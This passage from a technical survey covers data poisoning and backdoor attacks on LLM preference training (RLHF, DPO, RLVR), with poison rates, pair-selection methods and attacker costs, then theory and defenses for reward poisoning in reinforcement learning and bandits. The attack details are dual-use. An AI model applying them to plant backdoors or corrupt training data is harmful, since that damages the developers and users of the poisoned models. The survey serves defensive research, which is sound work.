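Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, attacked DPO using the same Anthropic data and a similar backdoor. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough when they chose the pairs carefully, but that DPO needed 4–5% when they chose the pairs at random. For PPO, they cite a figure of at least 4% from Rando and Tramèr.

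The attacker first trains a clean DPO model and finds the pairs in which that model most strongly favors the winning response. The attacker then adds the trigger to the prompts in those pairs and flips the labels. The scores below are for Llama 2 7B after five epochs. GPT-4 rated how harmful the poisoned model's responses were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned pairs | Chosen at random | Chosen by the attacker |
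|---|---|---|
| 212 (0.5%) | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| About 425 (1%) | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| About 1,700 (4%) | 3.43 | 4.24 |

By this measure, 212 well-chosen pairs did as much harm as 1,700 random ones. On a second measure, based on a clean reward model, the chosen pairs did somewhat less harm than the random ones, scoring 2.46 against 3.02. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs also worked better on some models than on others. On Mistral 7B, the second measure rose from 1.62 with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned to 4.57 with 1%.

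Rando and Tramèr had tried a similar selection, poisoning the pairs with the largest reward gap between the safe and harmful responses. Overall it did about as well as random choice, and slightly worse at a 0.5% poisoning rate. Selection may therefore help more against DPO than against a reward model. Comparing the two studies is not a fair test of this, though, because they used different training schedules and measures of success. After two epochs of DPO, the 212 selected pairs had raised the harm rating only to 2.09, compared with 1.99 for random pairs.

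The attacker also needs a copy of the model to choose pairs this way. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the most influential pairs for Llama 2, Mistral and Google's Gemma. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2's list had almost nothing in common with either. An attacker who ranks pairs using the wrong model would waste most of the flips.

Many annotators can only choose between responses and cannot write prompts, so they cannot add a trigger. Without a trigger, the attack on DPO took far more poisoned data. On Mistral 7B, flipping a carefully selected 25% of the labels (more than 10,000) had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random.

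Wang and colleagues needed only 5% without a trigger, and Baumgärtner and colleagues needed even less on their larger dataset. The amount of opposing evidence in the clean data could explain the difference. In the Anthropic data, thousands of pairs train the model to prefer safe answers, and an attack without a trigger has to outweigh them. An attack with a trigger targets a kind of prompt that no clean example covers. Similarly, the clean data contains little evidence against a brand name that hardly appears in the original responses. It also did little to oppose a preference for length, since Wang's reward model already scored the longer response higher in 42% of test pairs before the attack, which raised this only to 50%.

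### Training on automatically checked answers

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on problems whose answers a program can check. The program checks the model's final answer on a math problem against a reference answer, or runs the model's code against tests. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so an attacker has to corrupt the checker, the reference answers or the problems.

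Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoors in RLVR* that an attacker who cannot alter the checker can still corrupt a model by adding poisoned problems to the training set. Each poisoned problem combines an ordinary task with a harmful request, so that the model earns the reward only if it complies with the request. The checker still works as its owner intended, because the answer it rewards is correct.

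The attacker added 200 of these problems to datasets of 8,000 math problems, 10,000 programming problems or 13,000 science problems. Guo and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on each dataset. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models gave harmful responses 69% of the time, compared with 15% for models trained on clean data (both simple averages of the published results). Without the trigger, the poisoned models performed about as well as the clean ones on safety tests and ordinary tasks.

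Reinforcement learning helped the attacker here. The training algorithm samples eight responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A model trained to refuse harmful requests still complies occasionally, and when those rare responses score above average, the algorithm makes them more common. In RLHF, by contrast, a reward model must first learn the false preference, and may learn it only weakly.

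Guo and colleagues also compared training methods, using 50, 100 or 200 poisoned examples. RLHF was the hardest to poison. Supervised training, in which the model imitates written answers, was the easiest. There, 50 examples gave a success rate of 67%, about the same as 200 poisoned problems in RLVR. But the supervised backdoor carried over less well to different kinds of harmful tasks, where it succeeded 27% of the time with 50 examples and 39% with 200, compared with 82% for RLVR. Rando and Tramèr likewise found that their backdoor spread to new topics with PPO but not with supervised training alone.

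The RLVR attack depends on long instructions in every poisoned problem. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that these are easier to spot than the short triggers that work in supervised training.

### Are larger models harder to poison?

There is little evidence that larger models are harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr's attack began to work on language models with both 7 and 13 billion parameters when about 5% of the feedback was poisoned. Their reward models of those two sizes were also about equally easy to corrupt.

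In Guo's experiments, attacks on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models had an average success rate of 74% at 3 billion parameters, 64% at 7 billion and 63% at 14 billion. The rate fell modestly with size, but the choice of model family mattered at least as much, since attacks on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 succeeded 75% of the time. Guo and colleagues also attacked a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length before answering. After poisoned math training, it gave harmful responses 84% of the time, and slightly more often when its reasoning was longer. None of the language models in these studies had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies sell.

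### Share or number?

Researchers usually report the poisoned share of the data, which can hide large differences in the number of examples.

| Study | Model and training | Attacker's access | Goal | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2 7B and 13B, PPO | Writes prompts and labels pairs | Harmful answers to a trigger | About 2,100 (5%) | Backdoor works on new topics |
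| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Edits prompts and labels, has a copy of the model | Harmful answers to a trigger | 212 (0.5%) | Harm rating of 3.42 out of 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, PPO | Flips any label | Longer answers | About 16,500 (5%) | 86 tokens instead of 63 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 11B, best-of-N | Adds pairs | A name in a chosen tone | 3,500 (1%) or 2,000 (4.6%) | 18 of 24 attacks succeed |
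| Guo and colleagues | Five models, 3B to 14B, RLVR | Adds problems | Harmful answers to a trigger | 200 (about 2%) | Success rate of 69% |

Two of these attacks poisoned 5% of the data, but one needed eight times as many labels as the other. If an attack's success depends on the share of data poisoned, adding clean data forces the attacker to poison more examples, but it doesn't help the developer if success depends on the number of poisoned examples.

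Guo and colleagues found that 200 poisoned problems worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes. When they trained models on the 200 poisoned problems alone, the success rate (again a simple average of their results) was 67%, compared with 69% when thousands of clean problems were mixed in. Diluting the poison from 100% of the data to about 2% made no noticeable difference.

Rando and Tramèr came to the opposite conclusion, that the share of poisoned data probably matters more than the number of poisoned examples. With 3% of the data poisoned and two epochs of PPO, the model trained on poisoned prompts slightly more often than with 5% and one epoch, yet the backdoor was weaker. This evidence is fairly weak, because the second epoch repeated the same prompts instead of adding new ones, and they did not vary the size of the dataset.

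Both could be right about their own setting. The clean problems in Guo's experiments were ordinary math, science and programming tasks, which don't train the model to handle harmful requests. Rando and Tramèr's clean pairs were full of harmful prompts with safe winners, so adding more of them would strengthen the safety training that the attacker is trying to override. Nika and colleagues' theoretical guarantee, in which the number of added pairs grows with the dataset, also concerns clean pairs that counteract the attack.

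### What 1,000 labels would cost

One percent of 100,000 preference pairs is 1,000 labels. The estimates below are simple arithmetic on assumed working conditions, not market prices.

If a comparison takes a minute, an annotator needs about 17 hours to label 1,000 pairs, and the developer pays for the time. The main constraints on a dishonest annotator are the risk of losing the job and the limit on how many pairs one person sees. If 100 people share the work equally, one dishonest annotator controls 1% of the labels, and reaching 5% takes five people working together. Annotators also mostly can't choose which pairs to poison, since someone who sees a random 1% of the dataset would expect to see only two of the 212 pairs that Pathmanathan's attacker would choose.

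An outside user is limited by accounts and effort. If a service accepts at most ten ratings from each user, an attacker needs 100 accounts to submit 1,000 false ratings. Manipulating votes on a public forum can be more efficient. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the larger one Baumgärtner and colleagues used, takes its labels from Reddit upvotes and downvotes and has about nine pairs per prompt. Changing one reply's vote total could therefore flip several labels at once, especially where the totals are close. Baumgärtner and colleagues added finished pairs to the dataset instead of manipulating votes, so their results don't show how many votes an attacker would need. Guo and colleagues cite work by Hilel and colleagues (2025) on a more direct route, in which an attacker uses ordinary user feedback to plant unauthorized knowledge in a model shared by all users.

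A dataset supplier can rank every pair before choosing which labels to flip, and a short script can flip 1,000 or 16,500 of them. New pairs are also cheap to produce because a language model can write the poisoned replies, as one did for Baumgärtner and colleagues. The supplier's main risk is damage to its reputation if a customer finds out.

An attacker can poison a developer's clean data before it reaches the model. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attacker who runs the software platform on which a developer trains a model. The platform searches the developer's preference data for pairs on a chosen topic and flips some or all of their labels before training the reward model. This attacker needs no accounts or annotators, and a developer who inspects only the original dataset won't see the flipped labels.

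## When is poisoning impossible or too expensive?

An attacker who can change every reward by any amount can teach an agent almost any policy, but real attackers usually have less freedom. Ratings have a minimum and a maximum, and a filter may reject large changes. In some environments, the attacker would also have to keep changing rewards for as long as training lasts.

### A limit on each change

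Suppose the attacker can change each reward by at most $\Delta$. Zhang and colleagues calculated how far this attacker can shift the Q-values a Q-learning agent learns. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, a change of $\Delta$ at every step adds up to $\Delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$. After enough training, every learned Q-value therefore lies within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true one, provided the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed and the agent keeps trying every action.

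To reverse the agent's preference between two actions, the attacker can at best lower one Q-value by this amount and raise the other by the same amount. A gap larger than $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ is therefore safe. Zhang and colleagues derive two thresholds from this:

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - \max_{a\neq\pi^*(s)}Q^*(s,a)\Big],$$

$$\Delta_2 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\max_s\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - \max_{a\in\pi^\dagger(s)}Q^*(s,a)\Big].$$

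Here $\pi^*(s)$ is the best action in state $s$, and $\pi^\dagger(s)$ is the set of actions the attacker would accept there. If $\Delta$ is below $\Delta_1$, which depends on the smallest gap in any state, the agent eventually learns the true optimal policy despite the attack. If $\Delta$ is below $\Delta_2$, which depends on the largest gap the attacker has to overcome, the attacker can't enforce the target policy but may still be able to stop the agent from settling on the optimal one.

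Above a third threshold, the attacker can always enforce the target:

$$\Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\max_{s\in S^\dagger}\,\max\big(q_{\text{other}}(s) - q_{\text{target}}(s),\ 0\big).$$

$S^\dagger$ contains the states in which the attacker cares what the agent does. In such a state, $q_{\text{target}}(s)$ is the highest true Q-value among the actions the attacker accepts, and $q_{\text{other}}(s)$ is the highest among the rest. In each of these states, the attacker raises the Q-values of the actions it accepts by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ and lowers the others by the same amount. It has to change an action's reward by up to $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ to shift that action's value, and by up to $\gamma\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ more to cancel the shift in the next state's value. The total change is at most $\Delta$, so the attack stays within its limit.

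For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a single target state where the best action's Q-value is 1 higher than the target action's, enforcement is impossible if $\Delta$ is below 0.05 and possible if it is above 0.95. The theorems do not determine whether enforcement is possible for values in between.

The range is wide because the formulas don't account for where the actions lead. If both actions lead to the same next state, later rewards cancel out of the comparison, and an attacker who applies the same changes throughout training has to shift each action's reward by just over 0.5. If the actions lead to separate parts of the environment that the agent never leaves, a limit just above 0.05 is enough, because the attacker can raise every later reward in one part and lower every later reward in the other. But this attack also changes rewards when the agent does what the attacker wants,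 so its total cost grows in proportion to training time.

All three thresholds are proportional to a gap between Q-values, so Zhang and colleagues recommend designing rewards that leave large gaps between good and bad actions. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the gaps ten times as large, but this helps only if the attacker's limit stays the same. If the attacker can move a rating from one end of the scale to the other, the limit grows with the scale and the multiplication doesn't help. The guarantee also weakens for agents that plan further ahead. With the same gap of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the attack is certain to fail only if the attacker's limit is below 0.005.

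### Rewards with a fixed range

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies rewards that must stay between 0 and 1 even after an attacker changes them. The attacker keeps the total cost sublinear by interfering only when the agent departs from the target policy.

Their counterexample has two states, called A and B here, and each episode lasts two steps. At each step the agent can stay where it is or switch to the other state.

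| State | Average reward for staying | Average reward for switching |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the agent to always stay. Starting from A, staying twice earns 0.25 each time, or 0.5 in total. The agent could instead switch to B and then stay there for a reward of 0.6. The attacker can lower the reward for switching to 0, but it can't change the 0.6, because staying is the target action in B. Switching first therefore earns at least 0.6 in total, so the agent prefers it.

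An attacker who changes only the agent's actions also fails, because it can't make the target policy strictly best. When the agent tries to switch from A, the attacker can make the environment carry out "stay" instead, but the agent then earns 0.5, the same as under the target policy. If the attacker lets the switch go through, the agent earns 1.6.

The attack can succeed if the attacker can change both the agent's actions and its rewards. Whenever the agent deviates from the target action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The agent reaches the same state as if it had complied but loses that step's reward, so deviating at the first step lowers its total from 0.5 to 0.25. This works in every environment where the target actions have positive average rewards, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything else about the environment.

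If a learner's regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, the attack's cost does too, apart from logarithmic factors. The cost is also inversely proportional to the smallest average reward that a target action earns in any state. If that reward is 0.01, the agent loses only 0.01 by deviating from the target action in that state, so it may take a long time to learn not to. Rangi and colleagues show that no attack can do substantially better against every such learner, because at least one existing algorithm still learns well when the total corruption grows more slowly than the square root of training time.

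The counterexample depends on which states the agent visits when it follows the target policy. If every episode started in A, the agent would reach B only by deviating from that policy. An attacker free to change rewards in B could lower the reward for staying there at little total cost, and the target policy would then earn the most reward. If many episodes start in B, the attacker would have to keep making this change even while the agent follows the target policy.

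Rangi and colleagues show that an attacker can succeed by changing rewards alone when rewards have no upper or lower limit. The attacker estimates the average rewards during training, then subtracts enough from the reward for each deviation from the target behavior to outweigh anything the agent could gain later. Checking that rewards lie in their natural range can therefore force some attackers to control actions as well, which is possible for someone who controls a simulator but not for someone who submits ratings.

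### When options share features

In an ordinary bandit, the learner keeps a separate average for each arm, so the attacker can lower one arm's reward without affecting the others. Many real systems instead estimate rewards from features. A news site, for example, might predict clicks from an article's topic and length. In a linear bandit, an arm with features $x$ has an expected reward of $x^\top\theta$, and the learner estimates the parameters $\theta$ from all the arms together.

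Suppose the target arm has features (0.5, 0.5) and its two rivals have features (1, 0) and (0, 1). The rivals are worth $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and the target is worth their average, so it can never be worth more than both, whatever parameters the learner estimates. If the true parameters are 0.3 and 0.8, the target's reward is 0.55. An attacker who does not change this reward must keep the sum of the parameters at 1.1, so at best they can create a three-way tie at 0.55. A learner that gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried will then pick a rival.

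Now suppose the target is (1, 0), the only rival is (0, 1), and the parameters are the same. The target is worth 0.3 and the rival 0.8. The target's reward doesn't depend on $\theta_2$, so the attacker can make the rival appear to be worth 0.1 without changing the target's reward. The target then appears better by 0.2, and the attacker changes a reward only when the learner tries the rival.

*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives a general test for whether an attack can succeed. In the paper's example, the target arm has features (0, 1), the two rival arms have features (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and both reward parameters are 1. The target and the second rival therefore have a reward of 1, and the first rival has a reward of 3. If the learner picks the target almost every time, the target's true rewards keep the estimate of the second parameter close to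 1. The estimated rewards of the two rivals then add up to about 4, whatever the estimate of the first parameter is. At least one rival must have an estimated reward of about 2 or more, so the learner prefers it to the target.

If the arm (−1, 2) is removed, the attacker can pretend that the first parameter is −2, which lowers the remaining non-target arm's reward to 0. An extra arm can therefore protect an environment even if that arm is no better than the target.

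Wang and colleagues look for the false parameters that give the target arm the largest lead over the other arms while leaving the target's own reward unchanged. If this lead is positive, the attacker can make any no-regret learner pick the target nearly all the time at sublinear cost. Otherwise, at least one no-regret learner resists every sublinear-cost attack. The attacker can always succeed in an ordinary bandit, which is the special case where each arm has its own feature.

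The protection depends on the learner using the features. Wang and colleagues prove that LinUCB, the linear version of the UCB algorithm, resists attack in these environments. Ordinary UCB is also a no-regret learner, but it would not be protected. It would keep a separate average for each of the three arms in their example, so the attacker could lower each rival arm's average independently.

In an attackable environment, an attacker can still poison a learner designed to withstand corruption. Wang and colleagues designed an attack for an attacker who does not know the true parameters. The attacker first makes the target look best to observe its true rewards, then uses them to test whether the environment is attackable and to plan the rest of the attack. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the attack cost over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{3/4}$ against LinUCB and as $T^{4/5}$ against the corruption-tolerant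 Robust Phase Elimination. For a million rounds, these terms are about 32,000 and 63,000.

The attack succeeded against both learners in simulations with 30 arms, 10 features and 10,000 rounds. The researchers redrew each random environment until it was attackable, so the simulations don't measure how common robust environments are.

Balasubramanian and colleagues studied the same question in 2024 for combinatorial bandits, where the learner picks a combination of arms each round, such as the road segments of a route. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues cite this study as further evidence that the structure of some decision problems makes them resistant to reward poisoning.

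### A test for environments with several states

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the test to linear Markov decision processes (linear MDPs), where the rewards and the probabilities of reaching each next state are linear in the features $\phi(s,a)$ of a state and an action. This makes the Q-values linear in the features too. An environment with finitely many states and actions is a special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

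Let $\theta_h$ be the true reward parameters at step $h$ of an episode, and let $d$ be the number of features. The attacker looks for false parameters $\theta_h^\dagger$ that solve

$$
\begin{aligned}
\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon \quad \text{subject to}\quad
& Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge \epsilon + Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) \quad \text{for every } a\neq\pi^\dagger(s),\\
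& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h^\dagger = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h,\\
& \|\theta_h^\dagger\|_2 \le \sqrt d .
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two constraints apply at every step to each state that the target policy has a positive chance of visiting.

- The inequality between Q-values makes the target action better than every other action by at least $\epsilon$.
- The equality keeps the true reward for every target action, so the attacker pays nothing while the agent obeys.
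- The limit on the length of $\theta_h^\dagger$ keeps the false rewards on roughly the same scale as the true ones. Without it, an attacker with any positive margin could often enlarge it by imposing huge penalties.

The environment is attackable if $\epsilon^*$ is positive and intrinsically robust otherwise. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues calculate a margin of −0.1 for the two-state example from Rangi and colleagues, which is the target's 0.5 minus the alternative's 0.6.

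The program is convex, so standard software can solve it when the environment is finite and fully known. An owner could run it before training for each dangerous policy. As with the impossibility conditions for label flips, passing the test for one target does not rule out an attack on another. An attacker might settle for a policy close to its first choice, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also give a version that tests a set of policies the attacker would accept. This version applies only if all the policies in the set visit the same states. Otherwise, the owner has to check them separately.

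An attacker who doesn't know the environment must estimate the quantities in the test. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe a two-stage attack that does this, with a cost that grows as $T^{3/4}$ under many assumptions about the learner and the data. An environment that fails this attack's version of the test may still be vulnerable to a different attack.

### Why the sign of the margin matters

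If the margin $\epsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker keeps the cost sublinear as other online attackers do, by changing rewards only when the agent deviates from the target policy or reaches a state that policy never visits. Each episode with a deviation adds at least $\epsilon^*$ to the learner's regret under the false rewards, so for a given regret, a larger margin allows fewer such episodes. With a regret of 1,000 over a million episodes and a margin of 0.1, at most 10,000 episodes contain a deviation.

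If $\epsilon^*$ is negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that an algorithm called LSVI-UCB resists the attack. It estimates Q-values by linear regression and adds a bonus for features it has rarely seen. The proof assumes that a sublinear-cost attack succeeds and derives a contradiction:

1. The learner follows the target policy in nearly every episode, so it visits the states and actions on the target's path a number of times proportional to $T$.
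2. The attacker's total change is sublinear, so the average change on that path tends to zero. Working backwards from the last step of the episode, the learner's Q-value estimates on the path approach the true values.
3. The attacker can still influence the part of the parameters that is perpendicular to the features on the path, since this part has no effect on the target actions' values.
4. The learner keeps choosing the target actions even though their bonuses have almost vanished. Their estimated values must therefore be at least as high as their rivals', up to an error that tends to zero.
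5. These estimates yield false reward parameters that satisfy all the constraints with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts the assumption that $\epsilon^*$ is negative.

The case $\epsilon^* = 0$ has a separate, much shorter argument, limited to the kinds of reward change that the program describes. The example with the averaged target has a margin of exactly zero, but it has only one step, so the earlier theorem for linear bandits applies to it.

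The learner in the proof also differs from standard LSVI-UCB in its regression penalty, which pulls the parameters towards zero. The standard algorithm gives this penalty a constant weight of 1, but the proof requires a weight of $4HS\sqrt{dt}$ after $t$ episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ is the number of states and $d$ is the number of features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the algorithm is still a no-regret learner with this larger weight. But with 10 steps, 100 states and 50 features, the weight exceeds the number of episodes until episode 800 million. Before then, the penalty dominates the data, so this learner could be too slow to use in practice.

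Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues claim that any successful attack on an intrinsically robust environment needs a budget that grows linearly with training time, even against standard algorithms. Their proof supports this for the modified LSVI-UCB. Another no-regret learner might be easier to attack, as ordinary UCB is in the bandit example.

A linear cost can also fall within the attacker's budget. In the two-state example, the attacker can lower the switching reward to 0 and raise the reward for staying in A from 0.25 to just over 0.3. The target policy then earns just over 0.6 from A, which makes it the best policy. The attack costs about 0.1 in every obedient episode that starts in A, or 100 over a thousand such episodes and 100,000 over a million. The environment's structure therefore protects a long training run much better than a short one.

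### Tests on learned features

Simulated robots don't come with features in which their rewards and movements are linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used contrastive representation learning (CTRL) to train neural networks to find features that approximately have this property. Each training run produced different features, and the same task could test as attackable with one set and robust with another. They repeated the process, with early stopping and hand-tuned settings, until they had 100 attackable and 100 robust versions of each task.

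They then attacked each version for 20,000 episodes. The attacker wanted the robot in HalfCheetah to run backwards and the car in MountainCar to climb the opposite hill. It wanted the agent in Pendulum to hold the pendulum sideways instead of upright, and the agent in FrozenLake, a small grid world, to miss the goal.

The researchers checked whether the attacker's total cost flattened out relative to a straight line fitted to the start of the run, and whether the agent ended up with the target behavior. The table shows how often each result matched the test's prediction.

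| Task | Attackable: cost flattened | Attackable: target behavior learned | Robust: cost did not flatten | Robust: target behavior not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

Most of the test's errors were in versions it classified as robust, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a defender. In 12% of the MountainCar versions classified as robust, the agent still showed the target behavior. Some of these may not be real attack successes, because the researchers counted any car whose average position was left of its starting point, even if it never climbed the hill. But the attacks came from the same method as the test, so their failure in the remaining versions doesn't show that a different attack would fail too.

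Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that the test's result for a learned representation may not hold for the original environment, which is often non-linear. In their conclusion, they state more confidently that the test accurately predicts attack success in the original environments. The experiments fit the warning better, since the same task could pass or fail depending on the features. An owner who retrained the features would need to run the test again.

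## What can a defender infer from an attacker who spends as little as possible?

A minimum-cost attacker lowers the scores of rival policies only until they trail the target by the margin, so all the rivals it had to lower trail by exactly that margin. Banihashem and colleagues showed how a defender who sees only the poisoned rewards can use these ties to choose a policy with guaranteed performance under the true rewards.

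In this model, the defender plans offline, in an environment with finitely many states and actions. It knows how the environment moves the agent between states, and in the main version it also knows that the attacker minimizes the least-squares cost. It does not know the true rewards, the margin or the attacker's target policy, but it can easily find the target. If there was an attack, the target is the best policy under the poisoned rewards, because the attacker changed the rewards to make it the best.

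### What the ties reveal

In the earlier example with three actions, the attacker changed the true rewards of 10, 3 and 9 to 7, 8 and 7 to make action 2 the best by 1. The defender sees only the changed rewards. Action 2 has the highest, so it must be the target, and the other two actions are each exactly 1 below it.

Two facts about the cheapest attack narrow down what the true rewards could have been. The attacker never raises a rival, because that would cost something and make its task harder. It also never changes the sum of the three rewards. If the changes added up to more or less than zero, the attacker could subtract their average from each of them, which would leave every gap between the actions the same and lower the least-squares cost. The true rewards must therefore have the form

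$$(7+a,\ \ 8-a-b,\ \ 7+b), \qquad a \ge 0,\ b \ge 0.$$

The actual rewards correspond to $a=3$ and $b=2$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0, nobody has attacked. The defender can't tell these cases apart, so it looks for the policy whose worst result across the whole list is best.

Suppose the agent picks the three actions with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. Its true average reward is then

$$7 + p_2 + a\,(p_1 - p_2) + b\,(p_3 - p_2).$$

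Both $a$ and $b$ can be arbitrarily large. If the defender picks the target more often than action 1, the term $a(p_1-p_2)$ is negative and the true reward could be arbitrarily low. The same goes for action 3. The defender must therefore pick the target no more often than either rival. The worst case is then $7+p_2$, which is highest when $p_2$ is as large as possible, so the defender should pick each action a third of the time.

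This policy earns $(7+8+7)/3 = 22/3$, or about 7.33, under the poisoned rewards and the same amount, $(10+3+9)/3$, under the true ones, because the attacker left the sum of the three rewards unchanged. An agent that maximizes the poisoned rewards earns 8 under them but 3 under the true ones, where the best policy earns 10. Banihashem and colleagues' version of the example has seven actions. The attacker doesn't change the rewards of four of them because those rewards already trail by more than the margin, and the defender never picks those four actions.

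The defender's policy includes the target, action 2, because avoiding it and splitting evenly between the other two actions would earn only 7 if nobody had attacked. Here, that even split would truly earn 9.5. In general, it earns $7 + (a+b)/2$, which is more than 22/3 whenever the attacker raised the target's reward by more than 2/3. A defender with good reason to suspect a large attack should therefore avoid the target completely. The worst-case calculation does not account for such suspicions, and Banihashem and colleagues suggest a Bayesian version that would use prior knowledge to rule out implausible candidates.

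### The general method

With several states, an action also affects where the agent goes next, so the defender has to reason about whole policies. Let $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's score is the sum of the rewards weighted by these shares, written $\langle \psi^\pi, R\rangle$. As before, $\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}$ is the neighbor that matches the target policy except for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

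The defender computes how far each neighbor trails the target under the poisoned rewards. Let $\Theta$ be the set of pairs $(s,a)$ whose neighbors trail by exactly the margin. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the true rewards $R$ could have led to the poisoned rewards $\hat R$ if and only if

$$R = \hat R + \sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta} \alpha_{s,a}\left(\psi^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}} - \psi^{\pi_\dagger}\right), \qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge 0.$$

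The proof can be understood geometrically. The rewards under which the target beats every neighbor by at least the margin form a region with one flat face for each neighbor. The attacker moves from $R$ to the closest point in that region. If that point lies on a single face, the line from it back to $R$ is perpendicular to that face. If several faces meet there, the line is a combination of their perpendiculars with nonnegative weights. The vector in the brackets is the perpendicular to the face for $\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}$. Neighbors that trail by more than the margin have zero weight because the point doesn't touch their faces.

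Taking the score of any policy $\pi$ under both sides of the formula gives

$$\rho^\pi = \hat\rho^{\,\pi} + \sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\,\big\langle \psi^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}} - \psi^{\pi_\dagger},\ \psi^\pi\big\rangle .$$

The product in angle brackets plays the part of $p_1-p_2$ in the example. If it is negative for any tied pair, the true score could be arbitrarily low. If it is zero or positive for all of them, the true score is at least the poisoned score. The defender therefore solves

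$$\max_{\psi}\ \langle\psi,\hat R\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \big\langle \psi^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}} - \psi^{\pi_\dagger},\ \psi\big\rangle \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } (s,a)\in\Theta,$$

where $\psi$ must be an occupancy measure that some policy can produce. This last requirement means that the shares are never negative and that the time the agent spends in each state matches the rate at which it arrives there:

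$$\sum_a\psi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\sigma(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s',a',s)\,\psi(s',a').$$

Here $\sigma(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, and $P(s',a',s)$ is the probability that action $a'$ in state $s'$ leads to $s$. Everything is linear in $\psi$, so this is a linear program. The defense policy $\pi_D$ picks each action in proportion to its share of the time in that state:

$$\pi_D(a\mid s) = \frac{\psi(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\psi(s,a')}.$$

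The program always has a solution, because a policy that never takes the target's action satisfies every constraint. The solution comes with the guarantee

$$\rho^{\pi_D} \ \ge\ \hat\rho^{\,\pi_D},$$

so the defense policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as it appears to earn under the poisoned ones. The defender can compute the right-hand side in advance, and no other policy has a higher guaranteed score. The target policy's true score, by contrast, could be arbitrarily low if its product with any tied direction is negative.

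If the agent's actions have no effect on which states it visits, the program splits into a separate problem for each state. The defense policy then chooses with equal probability among the target action and the actions tied for second, as in the three-action example.

### A worked example with four states

Banihashem and colleagues applied the method to the attack on the four-state chain, in which the attacker wants always going right to appear best by a margin of 0.1. The table adds the defense policy's scores to those given earlier.

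| Score under | Best policy | Target policy | Defense policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.34 | −0.42 | 0.03 |
| Poisoned rewards | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

An agent that trusts the rewards loses 0.76 because of the attack, and the defense recovers 0.45 of that. The defense policy goes right in the first, second and fourth states, like the target, but in the third state it goes left 94% of the time.

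The published rewards show where this policy comes from. The attacker changed four of the eight rewards: going right from the second state fell from 0.50 to 0.13, going left from the third fell from 0.50 to 0.07, going right from the third rose from 0.50 to 0.61, and going right from the fourth rose from −0.50 to 0.19. The attacker lowered the first reward even though it wants the agent to go right from the second state. An agent that turns left in the third state keeps returning to the second, so it collects that reward much more often than an agent following the target policy, and lowering the reward hurts it more.

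These four changes match a single tie, since only one neighbor, the one that goes left in the third state, trails the target by exactly 0.1. All the possible true rewards therefore lie along one line that starts at the poisoned rewards. The defender knows the direction of the attacker's change to the rewards but not its size.

As in the three-action example, the defender gives up some true reward in case nobody attacked. Judging from the published rewards, an agent that always went left in the third state and otherwise copied the target would earn about 0.14 in true reward. Under the poisoned rewards it would earn only about 0.01, so its guaranteed score is lower than 0.03.

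### Can the defense do worse than obeying the attacker?

The guarantee covers only the defense policy's own score, so the target policy could still score higher. In an earlier version of the work, Banihashem and colleagues compared the two policies by how much each loses relative to the best policy under the true rewards.

If the agent's actions don't affect which states it visits, the defense policy's loss is at most

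$$\max\left\{|S|\,\epsilon,\ \ \tfrac12\,L + \tfrac{2|S|-1}{2}\,\epsilon\right\},$$

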